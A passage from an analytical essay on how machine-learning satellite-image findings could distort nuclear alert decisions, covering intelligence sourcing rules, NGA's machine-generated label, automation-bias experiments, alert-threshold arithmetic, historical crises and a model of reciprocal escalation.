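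ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) directs analysts to cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. For a claim about missing launchers, the citation should lead the reader back towards the image or the detection record rather than to a report that merely repeats the finding. A summary of the sources should also identify which ones meaningfully support or contradict each other. The summary is the natural place to warn that two findings came from the same picture, but the directive only "strongly encourages" analysts to include one.

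Another standard, from December 2024, sets out how agencies must cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. This should make it easier to tell when two commercial reports share a supplier, but citations do not measure how often two suppliers make the same error.

### Where scores and caveats drop out

ICD 203 predates today's widespread use of image-analysis software and does not mention machine learning. Under the directive, analysts should describe factors such as a source's "accuracy and completeness", so a careful analyst could include a model's error rate. But the directive does not specifically require a score, a threshold or an error rate.

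It is also unclear whether a machine finding counts as information or judgement. A finding such as "six launchers have left" rests on judgements that engineers built in beforehand, such as the choice of threshold, even though it looks like information from a satellite. An analyst who files it under information may follow all the formal distinctions in the directive and still present judgement as information.

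The invented passages below show how a finding might change on its way to leaders.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Detection record | No launchers above the threshold of 0.7; usual count six. Two objects under netting scored 0.64 and 0.58. Thin cloud over part of the yard. |
| Imagery report | Six launchers have probably left the base since Monday. |
| All-source assessment | Six launchers have probably left their base. We judge that nuclear preparations are very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because we depend heavily on one automated detection. |
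| Short version for leaders | Six launchers have left their base. Nuclear preparations are very unlikely. |

The most important caveat is lost first, when the imagery report records no launchers even though two objects just below the threshold may be launchers under netting. The full assessment keeps the word "probably", but the short version omits it, along with the low confidence and the mention of software. Each writer could defend the change as making the text clearer.

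Some rules for clear writing make these losses more likely. ODNI requires analysts to put their main message first, which helps busy readers but leaves the explanation for later paragraphs. It also forbids them from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. That is a good reason, but separating them lets an editor delete the sentence about confidence and leave a statement of probability that still reads as complete.

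Secrecy can also remove a finding's source from a report. Agencies write tearlines, versions of a report with fewer secrets that more people can read. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires tearlines at the lowest level of secrecy that still protects sensitive sources and methods. If a detector's capability is itself secret, the passage explaining how it produced the finding is an obvious candidate for removal. ICD 206 allows agencies to modify or remove source information from these versions when necessary.

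The same directive makes an exception for crises. If an agency cannot include the full sources in time, it may send the assessment without them and reissue it with them within 30 days. This is reasonable for an urgent warning, but 30 days may be too long in a nuclear crisis. The Soviet air force's stand-down in November 1983 lasted only about a week. Leaders could raise an alert, and the rival could respond, well before the full sources arrived.

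In a speech published by NGA, its director said that the agency's operations centre issues verbal notifications within seconds or minutes and follows them with written analysis the same night. A duty officer can mention uncertainty on the telephone, but the person who takes the call may repeat only the main point. ICD 203 is harder to apply to what someone remembers from a call than to a written product.

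### NGA's label for machine-generated intelligence

In 2025, NGA introduced a standard notice for intelligence products made by machines. Whitworth described it as a template that surrounds the product and contains the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes from images and maps). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes him as saying the notice shows readers that the product "has not been touched by human hands".

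The notice contains a matrix showing whether a machine handled the exploitation of the image (extracting information from it) or the dissemination of the product (sending it out). A program that only forwards an analyst's report adds little risk of misidentifying a launcher, but if a program both identifies the launcher and sends the report, nobody can catch a mistake before it reaches a reader. Software fills in the notice from information about each product.

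Whitworth said regional military commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know about the machine's role so that they can assess the product and perhaps ask further questions. Otherwise, they may not realise that AI has shaped what they are reading. His list suggests that fully automated findings can reach the highest levels of government, although he did not say how often they do or whether any concern nuclear forces.

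NGA declined to release an image of the template or its full text. Nothing in the public description suggests that the template gives an error rate, a score or the conditions in which the model performs badly. A reader told that software examined an image of a snowy base also needs to know how well the software performs in snow.

The label may also be missing from the findings that influence assessments most. It marks products of NGA's automated process, but an analyst at another agency might read one, accept its claim and write "imagery shows that six launchers have left" in a new report. A person wrote that report, and NGA has not said publicly whether it must repeat the label. Under ICD 206, a determined reader should be able to trace the claim to the labelled product through the citation, provided the citation has also been kept.

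There is no public sign that the label changed in 2026, though NGA could alter an unpublished template without announcing it. Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, still describes it as a measure from 2025. The agency's public plans in 2026 concerned wider use of AI. In June, Baker presented a forthcoming blueprint for using it throughout NGA's work, including intelligence collection, analysis and budgeting. As more products involve software at some stage, a label that shows only that a machine was involved will be less useful for telling them apart.

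### Experiments on advice from software

A label helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. They can trust software too much (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to disasters. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defences contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Standard practice had encouraged crews to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

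The largest experiment on such advice in a security setting tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

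After most answers, a supposed team member offered a suggestion, and participants could then change their answers. The experiment varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its suggestion was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice.

The estimated chance that participants would switch answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. Switching also varied with skill at the task. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

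The differences along the curve are modest, and its upper end is based on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an AI background scale from 0 to 1. The main measure counts every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower switching rate could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness.

To address part of this problem, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves, and looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

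| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the top two rows appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The bottom row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, which is why its figures are about twice as high. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often.

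Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The groups still differed after the analysis controlled for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

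The paper is less convincing when it interprets the 45% figures as algorithm aversion and concludes that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. It counts participants who did not switch as having rejected the advice, apparently including those whose original answer already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it can't have left out the many cases where the AI and the cadet agreed, and some unknown share of the supposed rejections must have been agreement.

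The cadets switched at almost the same rate for AI and human advisers, 6.5% and 6.1%. But they switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public showed almost no difference. Trained readers may therefore care less about whether a machine produced a finding than about how well its source has been tested. The public description of NGA's notice does not cover testing.

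However, the description of the adviser was unrelated to how often it was right, because correct and incorrect suggestions were chosen at random. The cadets were responding to a claim of testing that they could not verify. On a real intelligence product, a reassuring statement about testing could make readers trust a finding more even if the tests were done in another region or season.

### How far the results apply to intelligence work

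Neither experiment tested working intelligence analysts. Most of the army cadets will not spend their careers examining satellite images, and participants in both experiments worked alone. An imagery analyst may know a particular missile base well, consult colleagues and have hours to examine a picture. This should make a false finding easier to catch than in a seven-second test. However, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* that AI could leave less time for decisions and erode operators' skills.

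The order of work was also more favourable in the experiments, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice. At NGA, as Baker describes it, computer vision comes first. An analyst who sees a program's marks before forming an opinion has no earlier answer to defend and may be more easily swayed. Neither study tested this order, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to it.

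The experiments also differ from real monitoring, where important events are rare. In the experiments, the adviser was often wrong, and a friendly or enemy aircraft was always on the screen. A program that watches a missile base may be right every day for a year before it makes an important mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. On this evidence, people could find it harder to catch the remaining errors of a better detector.

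The experiments also measured only what people do when software gives an answer, so they could not show what happens when it flags nothing. An analyst who relies on software to choose which images to open may never see the one that shows launchers leaving, and will have no advice to reject. Nor did participants have to combine several reports and work out whether they shared a source, the step that makes the difference between 15% and 90% in the nuclear example.

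## How an assessment raises or lowers alert levels

An assessment changes an alert level only when someone with the authority to change it decides that the danger justifies the drawbacks and gives an order. That person can reasonably act on a danger that analysts have called "very unlikely".

### Who can change an alert level

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff created the DEFCON scale in 1959 after a communications mix-up during an exercise with Canada, according to the history website Bunk. The president or the secretary of defense can order a change, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs passes the order to commanders. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3 on 11 September 2001. Different forces can be at different levels. The people who receive the order may not know what it means. When the captain of the battleship Wisconsin announced DEFCON 2 in January 1991, one of his officers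 looked it up in a spy novel, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*.

American leaders receive written assessments, briefings and telephone calls from intelligence agencies, along with advice from military commanders. These leaders would not normally see a detector's scores. The detailed rules for changing an alert level are not public.

Even less is known about the other countries. In Russia, the president can order a change in alert level. On 27 February 2022, Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his defence minister and chief of the general staff to put the country's deterrent forces into a "special regime of combat duty". Outside specialists did not recognise this as an established readiness level, and American officials saw no reason to change their own forces' alert level. Putin cited Western sanctions and hostile statements rather than any sign of nuclear preparations, so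 the order was at least partly a message.

China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The government wrote in a 2008 defence white paper that its missile force would go on alert if China came under nuclear threat, but it did not define such a threat. According to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, AI already strengthens China's command and surveillance functions, while Chinese experts worry that it could intensify escalation.

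In India, a Political Council chaired by the prime minister authorises nuclear use, and a second council under the national security adviser gives it information. The cabinet said in January 2003 that it had reviewed procedures for various stages of alert, but it did not publish them. Pakistan's equivalent is the National Command Authority, also chaired by the prime minister. During the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistani officials said they would convene the authority, as Shah, Shahzad and colleagues reported for Reuters. Pakistan later denied reports that the prime minister had called a meeting, according to Gujarat Samachar's *How India’s strategic attack at Nur Khan*.

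According to an analysis quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, nuclear pressure between India and Pakistan often takes the form of "rhetorical noise" rather than movement up a prescribed alert scale. Foreign analysts therefore cannot assume that announcements and changes in readiness will always coincide.

### When precaution pays

A simple rule explains why leaders may act on weak evidence. Let p be the probability of an attack, C the downside of raising the alert level, and L the loss that the alert would avert if the attack came. Raising the alert level is worthwhile if pL > C, so even a small p can justify it when L is much larger than C.

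p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

A farmer can use the same rule to decide when a frost forecast justifies the cost of protecting an orchard. For a nuclear alert, suppose a country would lose 1,000 units in an attack if its forces were at peacetime readiness, but 800 if they were on alert, because more of them would survive. The alert would reduce the loss from an attack by 200 units and would itself cause a loss of 1 unit.

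p > 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%

In the earlier invented example, a single flag from an image program raised the estimated probability of nuclear preparations from 0.1% to 9%. Even if only one in ten such preparations led to an attack, the probability of an attack would be 0.9%, still above the threshold. A leader could therefore be right to raise the alert level even when analysts had correctly reported that preparations were very unlikely.

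Under this rule, a mistake in combining evidence matters when it moves the estimated probability across the threshold for acting. Two flags implied a 15% chance of preparations if the programs shared half of their false alarms and 90% if their errors were independent. Both figures exceed the 0.5% threshold for a cheap precaution. But evacuating cities might cost 100 units and avert a loss of 300, which would raise the threshold to 33%. An analyst who overlooked the shared errors could then lead a government to order an evacuation it should not.

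Raising the alert level when the probability of attack is low produces many false alerts. If a government did so every time the chance reached exactly 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 alerts would be false. The policy can still be worthwhile if false alerts cost only fuel and overtime.

### When an alert can provoke an attack

The simple rule leaves out any effect of the alert on the rival's decision. The rival may see bombers leaving their bases and believe that an attack is coming. Let q be the chance that the alert provokes an attack by a rival that would not otherwise have attacked, and let A be the loss from an attack on alerted forces, which is 800 units in this example. The alert then adds an expected loss from provocation.

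p × L > C + (1 − p) × q × A

Rearranging gives the new threshold.

p > (C + q × A) ÷ (L + q × A)

An alert may also deter a rival that was planning to attack. The table shows the threshold if an alert deters no planned attacks and if it deters half of them.

| Chance that the alert provokes an attack | Threshold without deterrence | Threshold if it deters half of planned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
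| 1% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 17% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 29% | 12% |

If the probability of an attack is the 9% from the single flag, an alert that deters no attacks stops being worthwhile once its chance of provoking one exceeds about 2%. If the alert would deter half of planned attacks, it is still worthwhile when that chance is 5%. Nobody can measure either effect well, because there have been few nuclear alerts and historians still disagree about how the other side saw them.

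False alerts also become much more dangerous. If each of the 199 unnecessary alerts had a 1% chance of provoking an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 86%.

Some measures protect forces without making them much more threatening. A commander can move bombers to other airfields without loading nuclear weapons, or cancel leave without moving any forces. Such steps may be less likely to provoke the rival, but they can deter the rival only if it can see them. A government that wants to deter an attack has to accept some risk of frightening a rival that was not planning one.

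The thresholds also affect when an alert ends. Once bombers have dispersed, the government has incurred much of the cost, and keeping them away for another day may cost only 0.2 units. Under the simple rule, staying on alert is then worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, although starting the alert required 0.5%. A government that raised its alert level because of a false finding could therefore maintain it after much of the evidence had been discredited. The risk of provocation lasts as long as the alert does, which is a reason to stand down sooner.

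### The American alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. President Nixon later complained that the CIA had called war unlikely the day before the attack. By 24 October, Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that Moscow might send troops on its own if the Americans would not act, according to Russia Matters.

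American intelligence had also detected what looked like radiation from a Soviet freighter heading for Egypt, and American officials concluded that Moscow was sending nuclear warheads to Cairo. Acton and Blanchette (2019) describe the detector as unreliable and consider the officials' conclusion almost certainly wrong. Two Soviet amphibious ships, used to land troops, were also nearing Egypt. The historian Tim Naftali found this in CIA briefings declassified decades later, according to Israel National News.

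Nixon did not take part in the decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* reports that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, tried to reach him at 9:50 that evening and learned he had gone to bed. Kissinger gathered senior officials, and early on 25 October he and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered DEFCON 3 in the president's name. Paratroopers prepared to deploy, and B-52 bombers flew back from Guam to the United States, according to The National Interest's *In 1973, America and Russia Almost Fought a Nuclear War over Syria*.

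The radiation reading probably contributed to the alert, but its importance is uncertain. Acton and Blanchette write that the United States raised the alert "partly in response" to the supposed warheads. The National Security Archive instead says that Brezhnev's letter prompted the alert, which was meant to deter Soviet intervention. The letter alone could have justified an alert for that purpose, so the United States might have raised it even without the false inference about warheads.

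Even a correct reading would have shown only that something on the ship was radioactive. It took further inferences to conclude that the cargo was warheads, that they were for Egypt, and that Moscow might let someone use them. A machine-learning finding that a missile base is empty requires similar inferences before it becomes a warning of attack.

Related claims about Soviet missiles added to the confusion. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) argues that Israel misread American intelligence about Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, overestimated the nuclear threat and staged its own nuclear alert in mid-October, which the Soviets could not explain. The magazine Aviation Week then claimed in its 5 November issue that American satellites had photographed nuclear warheads near Scud launchers outside Cairo. According to JTA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt Poised to Strike Israeli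 Cities*, the magazine said the missiles had left a Soviet port on 12 September, before the war began. The claim therefore did little to confirm what the freighter carried in late October. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, calls the intelligence about nuclear-armed Scuds erroneous.

Naftali thinks that Kissinger panicked, and Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, calls the alert "a very questionable move". A later analysis summarised by Russia Matters attributes Soviet behaviour to bad crisis management rather than an attempt to undermine American influence. According to Israel National News, the alert alarmed the Soviets, who tried to calm the situation, and the United States lifted it the next day. Soviet troops never arrived, which could mean that the alert deterred them, as its defenders can argue, or that Brezhnev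 had been bluffing.

### Reported Pakistani preparations

In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that India and Pakistan had come close to nuclear war in the spring of 1990. According to his sources, American intelligence had seen a truck convoy travel from a suspected nuclear storage site to a Pakistani air base, where F-16s stood ready with pilots on board, and inferred that Pakistan was arming the aircraft with nuclear weapons. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Hersh that it was the most dangerous nuclear situation of his time in government.

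Other officials who had worked on the crisis rejected much of this account, including Robert Oakley and William Clark, the American ambassadors to Pakistan and India. Both said they knew of no credible evidence that Pakistan had deployed nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals in May, and tensions eased. The visit was a sensible precaution even if the nuclear reports were wrong, because the two countries could have fought a conventional war.

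In a similar case in 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and fought Indian forces near the town of Kargil. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. In Washington on 4 July, Clinton asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles. By Riedel's account, Sharif seemed taken aback and said that India was probably doing the same. Sharif agreed that day to withdraw to the Line of Control.

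Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army at the time, later called talk of nuclear preparations preposterous and wrote that the country did not yet have an operational nuclear force. He had an obvious interest in denying the report, and Riedel's account gives little detail about what intelligence agencies had seen. If Pakistan did move missiles, it may have been preparing to fire them, protecting them from India or sending a signal to Washington. As in 1990, the United States responded with diplomacy, which requires few resources and is much less likely than an alert to provoke an attack.

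The public record of later crises has similar gaps. On 9 May 2025, during another conflict between India and Pakistan, "alarming intelligence" led Vice President JD Vance to call India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) notes that press reports gave little indication of what Washington had seen. The United States may have detected preparations to launch short-range missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. Pakistan's public statements about its National Command Authority cannot have prompted the call, because they came the following morning.

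The assessments of 1973, 1990 and 1999 were human judgements, so they can only illustrate what could happen with a machine-learning finding. They cannot show how often machine-learning errors affect alert levels. If the wider record contained no case of such an error, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. According to Podvig (2025), documentary evidence of Soviet nuclear accidents is "virtually nonexistent", and most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A government that raised its alert level because of a software error would also have good reasons to keep that secret.

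### A false launcher count, hour by hour

This invented example begins with a mistaken count at the six-launcher base, when the two countries are already in a crisis. The rival has sent extra submarines to sea, cancelled army leave and held civil defence drills. Together, these actions give it 7 points on the earlier checklist, three short of a warning.

| Time | Event | What could stop the error |
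|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | A satellite photographs the base after a night of snow. All six launchers are in the yard under netting. | A radar image taken at the same time |
| 06:10 | The detector reports no launchers. Two objects score 0.64 and 0.58, just below the threshold of 0.7. | A rule that sends snowy images and near misses to an analyst |
| 06:15 | Another program compares zero with the usual six and flags the base. | An analyst who knows the yard and opens the image |
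| 07:00 | The flag directs a second satellite to nearby roads, where software marks a timber truck as a possible launcher. | A note of how often such searches find lookalikes |
| 08:00 | The missing launchers add 3 points, and the checklist reaches 10. | A display showing that those points rest on an unchecked machine finding |
| 09:30 | Analysts write that six launchers have "probably" left, with low confidence. A radar image is due at 13:00. | A reviewer who sees that the truck and the checklist warning both depend on the first count |
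| 11:00 | The short version for leaders omits "probably", the low confidence and the coming radar image. | An editor who keeps them |
| 12:00 | The defence secretary orders bombers to disperse. | A decision to wait for the radar image |
| 13:00 | The radar image shows six large metal objects in the yard. Analysts correct their report, but nobody tells the officers moving the bombers. | A list of everyone who received the original report |
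| 14:00 | The first bombers take off. | A recall order |

The error would have been easiest to stop at 06:15, when an analyst could have opened the image and perhaps noticed the shapes under the netting. By noon, the original mistake had produced a count, a sighting and a warning score that appeared to support one another. People had been involved since at least 09:30, and each could have acted reasonably on the information they had.

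The defence secretary might have waited if the briefing had mentioned the radar image. Suppose the chance of attack at noon is 9%, spread evenly over the next three days. The chance of an attack in the next hour is then 0.125%. If an alert would avert a loss of 200 units in an attack, waiting an hour adds an expected loss of 0.25 units, while a reassuring image could avoid the full 1 unit lost by raising the alert. Waiting is probably the better choice. If the 9% is concentrated in the next 12 hours, the expected loss from waiting an hour rises to 1.5 units, and waiting is no longer justified under the simple rule. A risk of provocation would strengthen the case for waiting in both cases.

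Leaders therefore need a summary that includes how soon the attack might come and when better evidence will arrive, as well as the attack's probability.

The 13:00 correction also has to reach the officers preparing the bombers, who may never read it if it appears only in a new imagery report. At 14:00, it is still possible to recall the aircraft, but the rival may have seen them leave. By then the error has caused a real change in military readiness, which the rival's own software might correctly detect.

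### Evidence that activity is routine

Better analysis can also prevent an unnecessary alert. In the example, software trained on snowy images might have found the launchers, and a program that compared the base with past winters might have shown that crews usually cover the launchers after snow. AI can make such comparisons across years of images much faster than people can.

Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, but notes the shortage of data from nuclear crises. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that AI improves strategic warning but also adds uncertainty that could lead to inadvertent escalation.

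Reassuring evidence has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose an image program finds that activity at a missile base matches an annual exercise. It reports a match for 80% of real exercises, but also for 20% of attack preparations, because a rival can use an exercise as cover. The finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and lowers the chance of attack from 9% to about 2%.

Under the simple cost rule, a 2% chance of attack still justifies an alert because the threshold is 0.5%. If the alert has a 1% chance of provoking an attack and no deterrent effect, the threshold rises to 4.3%, and the government should stay at its current alert level. Reassuring evidence is therefore more likely to change the decision if leaders take the danger of provocation seriously.

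The same information can also help a state attack. Hersman, Younis and colleagues, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, question the long-held assumption that better awareness of a rival's forces makes crises safer. One risk they identify is technology that lets a state act before its adversary can complete a plan, such as a sensor that detects mobile missiles moving before launch. A program that correctly reports six launchers still in their yard can calm the government that owns the program, but it also gives that government the launchers' location.

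During the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, American officials detected enough movement in both countries' nuclear arsenals to be alarmed. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called both governments during the night to persuade each that the other "was not preparing for nuclear war", according to his memoir, which The New York Times' *India vs. Pakistan Is Also U.S. vs. China* (2025) quotes. This is Pompeo's own account, and it does not show how much his calls changed. It suggests that reassuring nuclear rivals can require an outside government that both will listen to, as well as a correct assessment.

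### Rhombus Power's claim

Officials at Rhombus Power, an American forecasting company, told Politico that its software had helped de-escalate a flare-up between India and Pakistan. They said it had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation "but was not", as The New Republic quotes them.

The claim is plausible, since image analysis can realistically show that unusual activity has a harmless explanation. But it comes from a company that sells such analysis, and The New Republic offers no independent confirmation. Its account also does not identify the crisis, the bases, the activity or the officials who received the analysis.

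Rhombus would deserve credit for calming the crisis only if the activity was harmless and some officials feared otherwise, or were likely to. The company's finding must also have reached them before they decided what to do, and changed their decision. A dated report from Rhombus would support part of this, but someone in one of the governments involved would need to confirm the rest. Even if the software correctly identified routine activity, the crisis might have calmed down anyway.

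A company can also publicise the time its software was right and not mention the times it called real preparations routine. To judge whether such software makes crises safer, a government would need the full record of the software's reassuring findings, including the wrong ones. A false reassurance can leave forces exposed, so reassuring findings need as much checking as alarming ones.

### An adviser that argues for restraint

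*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert is false and present the case for restraint to frightened decision-makers. The algorithm is meant for tactical warning, when leaders believe missiles are already on their way. A similar program could search for harmless explanations of an empty missile base, such as snow, maintenance or a scheduled exercise.

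Sankaran's argument rests partly on people who made such judgements. Petrov dismissed the Soviet satellite warning in September 1983. Two months later, when Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, recommended against raising readiness. Raising it could have seemed to confirm Soviet fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since he did not know how worried the Soviets might be.

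Perroots's decision is hard to use as a model for software. The board credited him with good instinct but said he had acted without knowing the wider situation. A program with better information might have recognised the Soviet alert as real and unusual, and given commanders more reason to respond. Restraint was right because of how the Soviets might have reacted, which is a separate question from whether the evidence of their alert was accurate.

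The adviser, like a warning model, would lack real attacks to train on. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alerts and early-warning failures, but a program that always answered "false alarm" would get all of those examples right and still miss the first real attack.

If an adviser is designed to recommend restraint whether or not an attack is coming, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack. Its value lies in finding facts that an analyst can check, such as that crews covered certain launchers after each of the last eight snowfalls, or that two objects under netting scored just below the detection threshold.

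## How the watched side reacts

In the invented example of the miscounted base, the first bombers take off an hour after a radar image shows six large objects still in the rival's yard. The rival does not know about the snow, the netting or the correction. Its own satellites correctly show bombers leaving their airfields during a crisis. Its leaders now face the same decision the defence secretary faced at noon, but with better evidence, and they order the launchers out.

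That evening the first country's satellites photograph an empty yard, so the morning's false report is now true. Officials who never saw the correction will think the software was right all along, and some who saw it may decide the correction was wrong.

A watched state can also react to what it thinks its rival can do, before the rival does anything. If its leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that foreign satellites and software can follow their launchers, they may send the launchers out earlier, give field commanders more authority, or plan to fire as soon as sensors report an attack.

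### When the rival's answer looks like proof

Suppose the wider crisis led analysts to put the chance of nuclear preparations at 9% before the launchers moved. They expect a state that is preparing an attack to send its launchers out 95% of the time. In ordinary weeks, the launchers are out on 1% of days. If analysts compare those two figures, they get a likelihood ratio of 95 for the empty yard, which raises their estimate from 9% to 90%.

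But the 1% comes from days when nobody was threatening the rival. Once foreign bombers have dispersed, a frightened government with no plan to attack might still send its launchers out 80% of the time.

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

The chance then rises only from 9% to about 10%. Both calculations use the same picture and differ only in whether the analysts allowed for their own country's bombers. An analyst who follows the rival's missile bases may not know that the bombers have moved. A single timeline of both sides' alert measures would help.

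The order of events also matters, because launchers that left before the bombers cannot have been reacting to them. In the example, the 13:00 radar image is the most useful evidence because it shows the launchers still in their yard an hour before the first take-off. Without it, analysts would have only a snowy picture from 06:00 and an empty yard in the evening, and could not tell which side moved first.

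### A simple model of reciprocal alerts

A false finding can raise alert levels beyond the first response to it, because each country reacts to the other. Suppose a country moves up one level on its alert scale because of a false finding. Its rival answers each level it sees with a fraction b of a level, and the first country answers each level the rival adds with a fraction a of a level. The rival therefore moves up by b, the first country moves up by another a × b, the rival answers that increase, and so on.

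first country's total = 1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

If ab is below 1, each addition is smaller than the last and the first country's total settles at 1 ÷ (1 − ab). If ab is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and the total grows without limit. The rival's total is b times the first country's.

| Reaction of each side (a and b) | First country's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 |
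| 0.5 | 1.33 steps | 0.67 steps |
| 0.9 | 5.3 steps | 4.7 steps |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

If each side responds to the other's alert increase with an increase half as large, a false one-step increase by the first country grows by a third. If each response is 90% as large, the first country's increase grows to about 5.3 steps, although each side still does slightly less than the other did. The American DEFCON scale has only four steps between its lowest and highest levels, so the first country would reach maximum readiness.

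Whether the growth stops depends only on the product of a and b. If one side overreacts with 1.2 steps for every step it sees, and the other responds with 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the total settles at 2.5. If either side does not respond at all, the false step stays at 1. Two historical cases are encouraging. In 1973 Soviet leaders responded to DEFCON 3 by trying to calm the situation, and in 1983 General Perroots advised against responding to the Soviet alert. These are far too few to estimate a or b.

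In the model, at 0.5, three-quarters of the growth comes in the first exchange, so a later correction prevents little. At 0.9, the first exchange accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, so two nervous governments have more to gain from a late correction than two calm ones, provided they act on it.

Better surveillance can make the reactions larger. Suppose each side would answer every step it noticed with 0.9 of a step, but its sensors detect only half of the other's steps. The effective reaction is 0.45, and a false step grows to a total of 1.25. If new software lets both sides notice everything, the reaction rises to 0.9 and the total to 5.3, even with no more false positives. But a government that sees more may also see that the other side has left its warheads in storage, and react less to each step. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most writing on AI and future war deals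 with risks such as "flash wars" and gives less attention to the bargaining advantages of better information.

The term "flash war" comes from an analogy with financial markets. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article, recounts Paul Scharre's example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices lost nearly 9% within minutes as trading programs placed orders in response to one another, then recovered within the hour. Two sides responding to satellite findings about each other can raise their alert levels through the same kind of feedback, but more slowly, because people decide at each turn and bombers need hours to move. This leaves time for someone to ask what the other side is reacting to.

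### What the model leaves out

The model treats all steps as equal and all reactions as constant. In practice, a government might ignore cancelled leave and dispersed bombers, then respond massively when warheads leave storage. Averaging these reactions into a single fraction would hide the massive response, which matters most. The fraction may also rise during a crisis, so it could go from 0.5 to 0.9 for the same pair of states.

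The model also doesn't explain well how alerts end. If both sides matched each other's reductions in alert level as readily as increases, reversing the first mistaken increase would undo the rest. But staying on alert is easier than going on alert, and neither government wants to stand down first, so both could remain at a higher level even after learning that the original report was wrong. The model also cannot represent a telephone call between leaders, which could break the sequence.

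Finally, the model outputs a number of alert steps, not a probability of war. Two forces at high readiness may stand down after a week without fighting. The danger is that each side now has more weapons ready to fire and is watching for signs that the other is about to fire.

### Fear of being tracked

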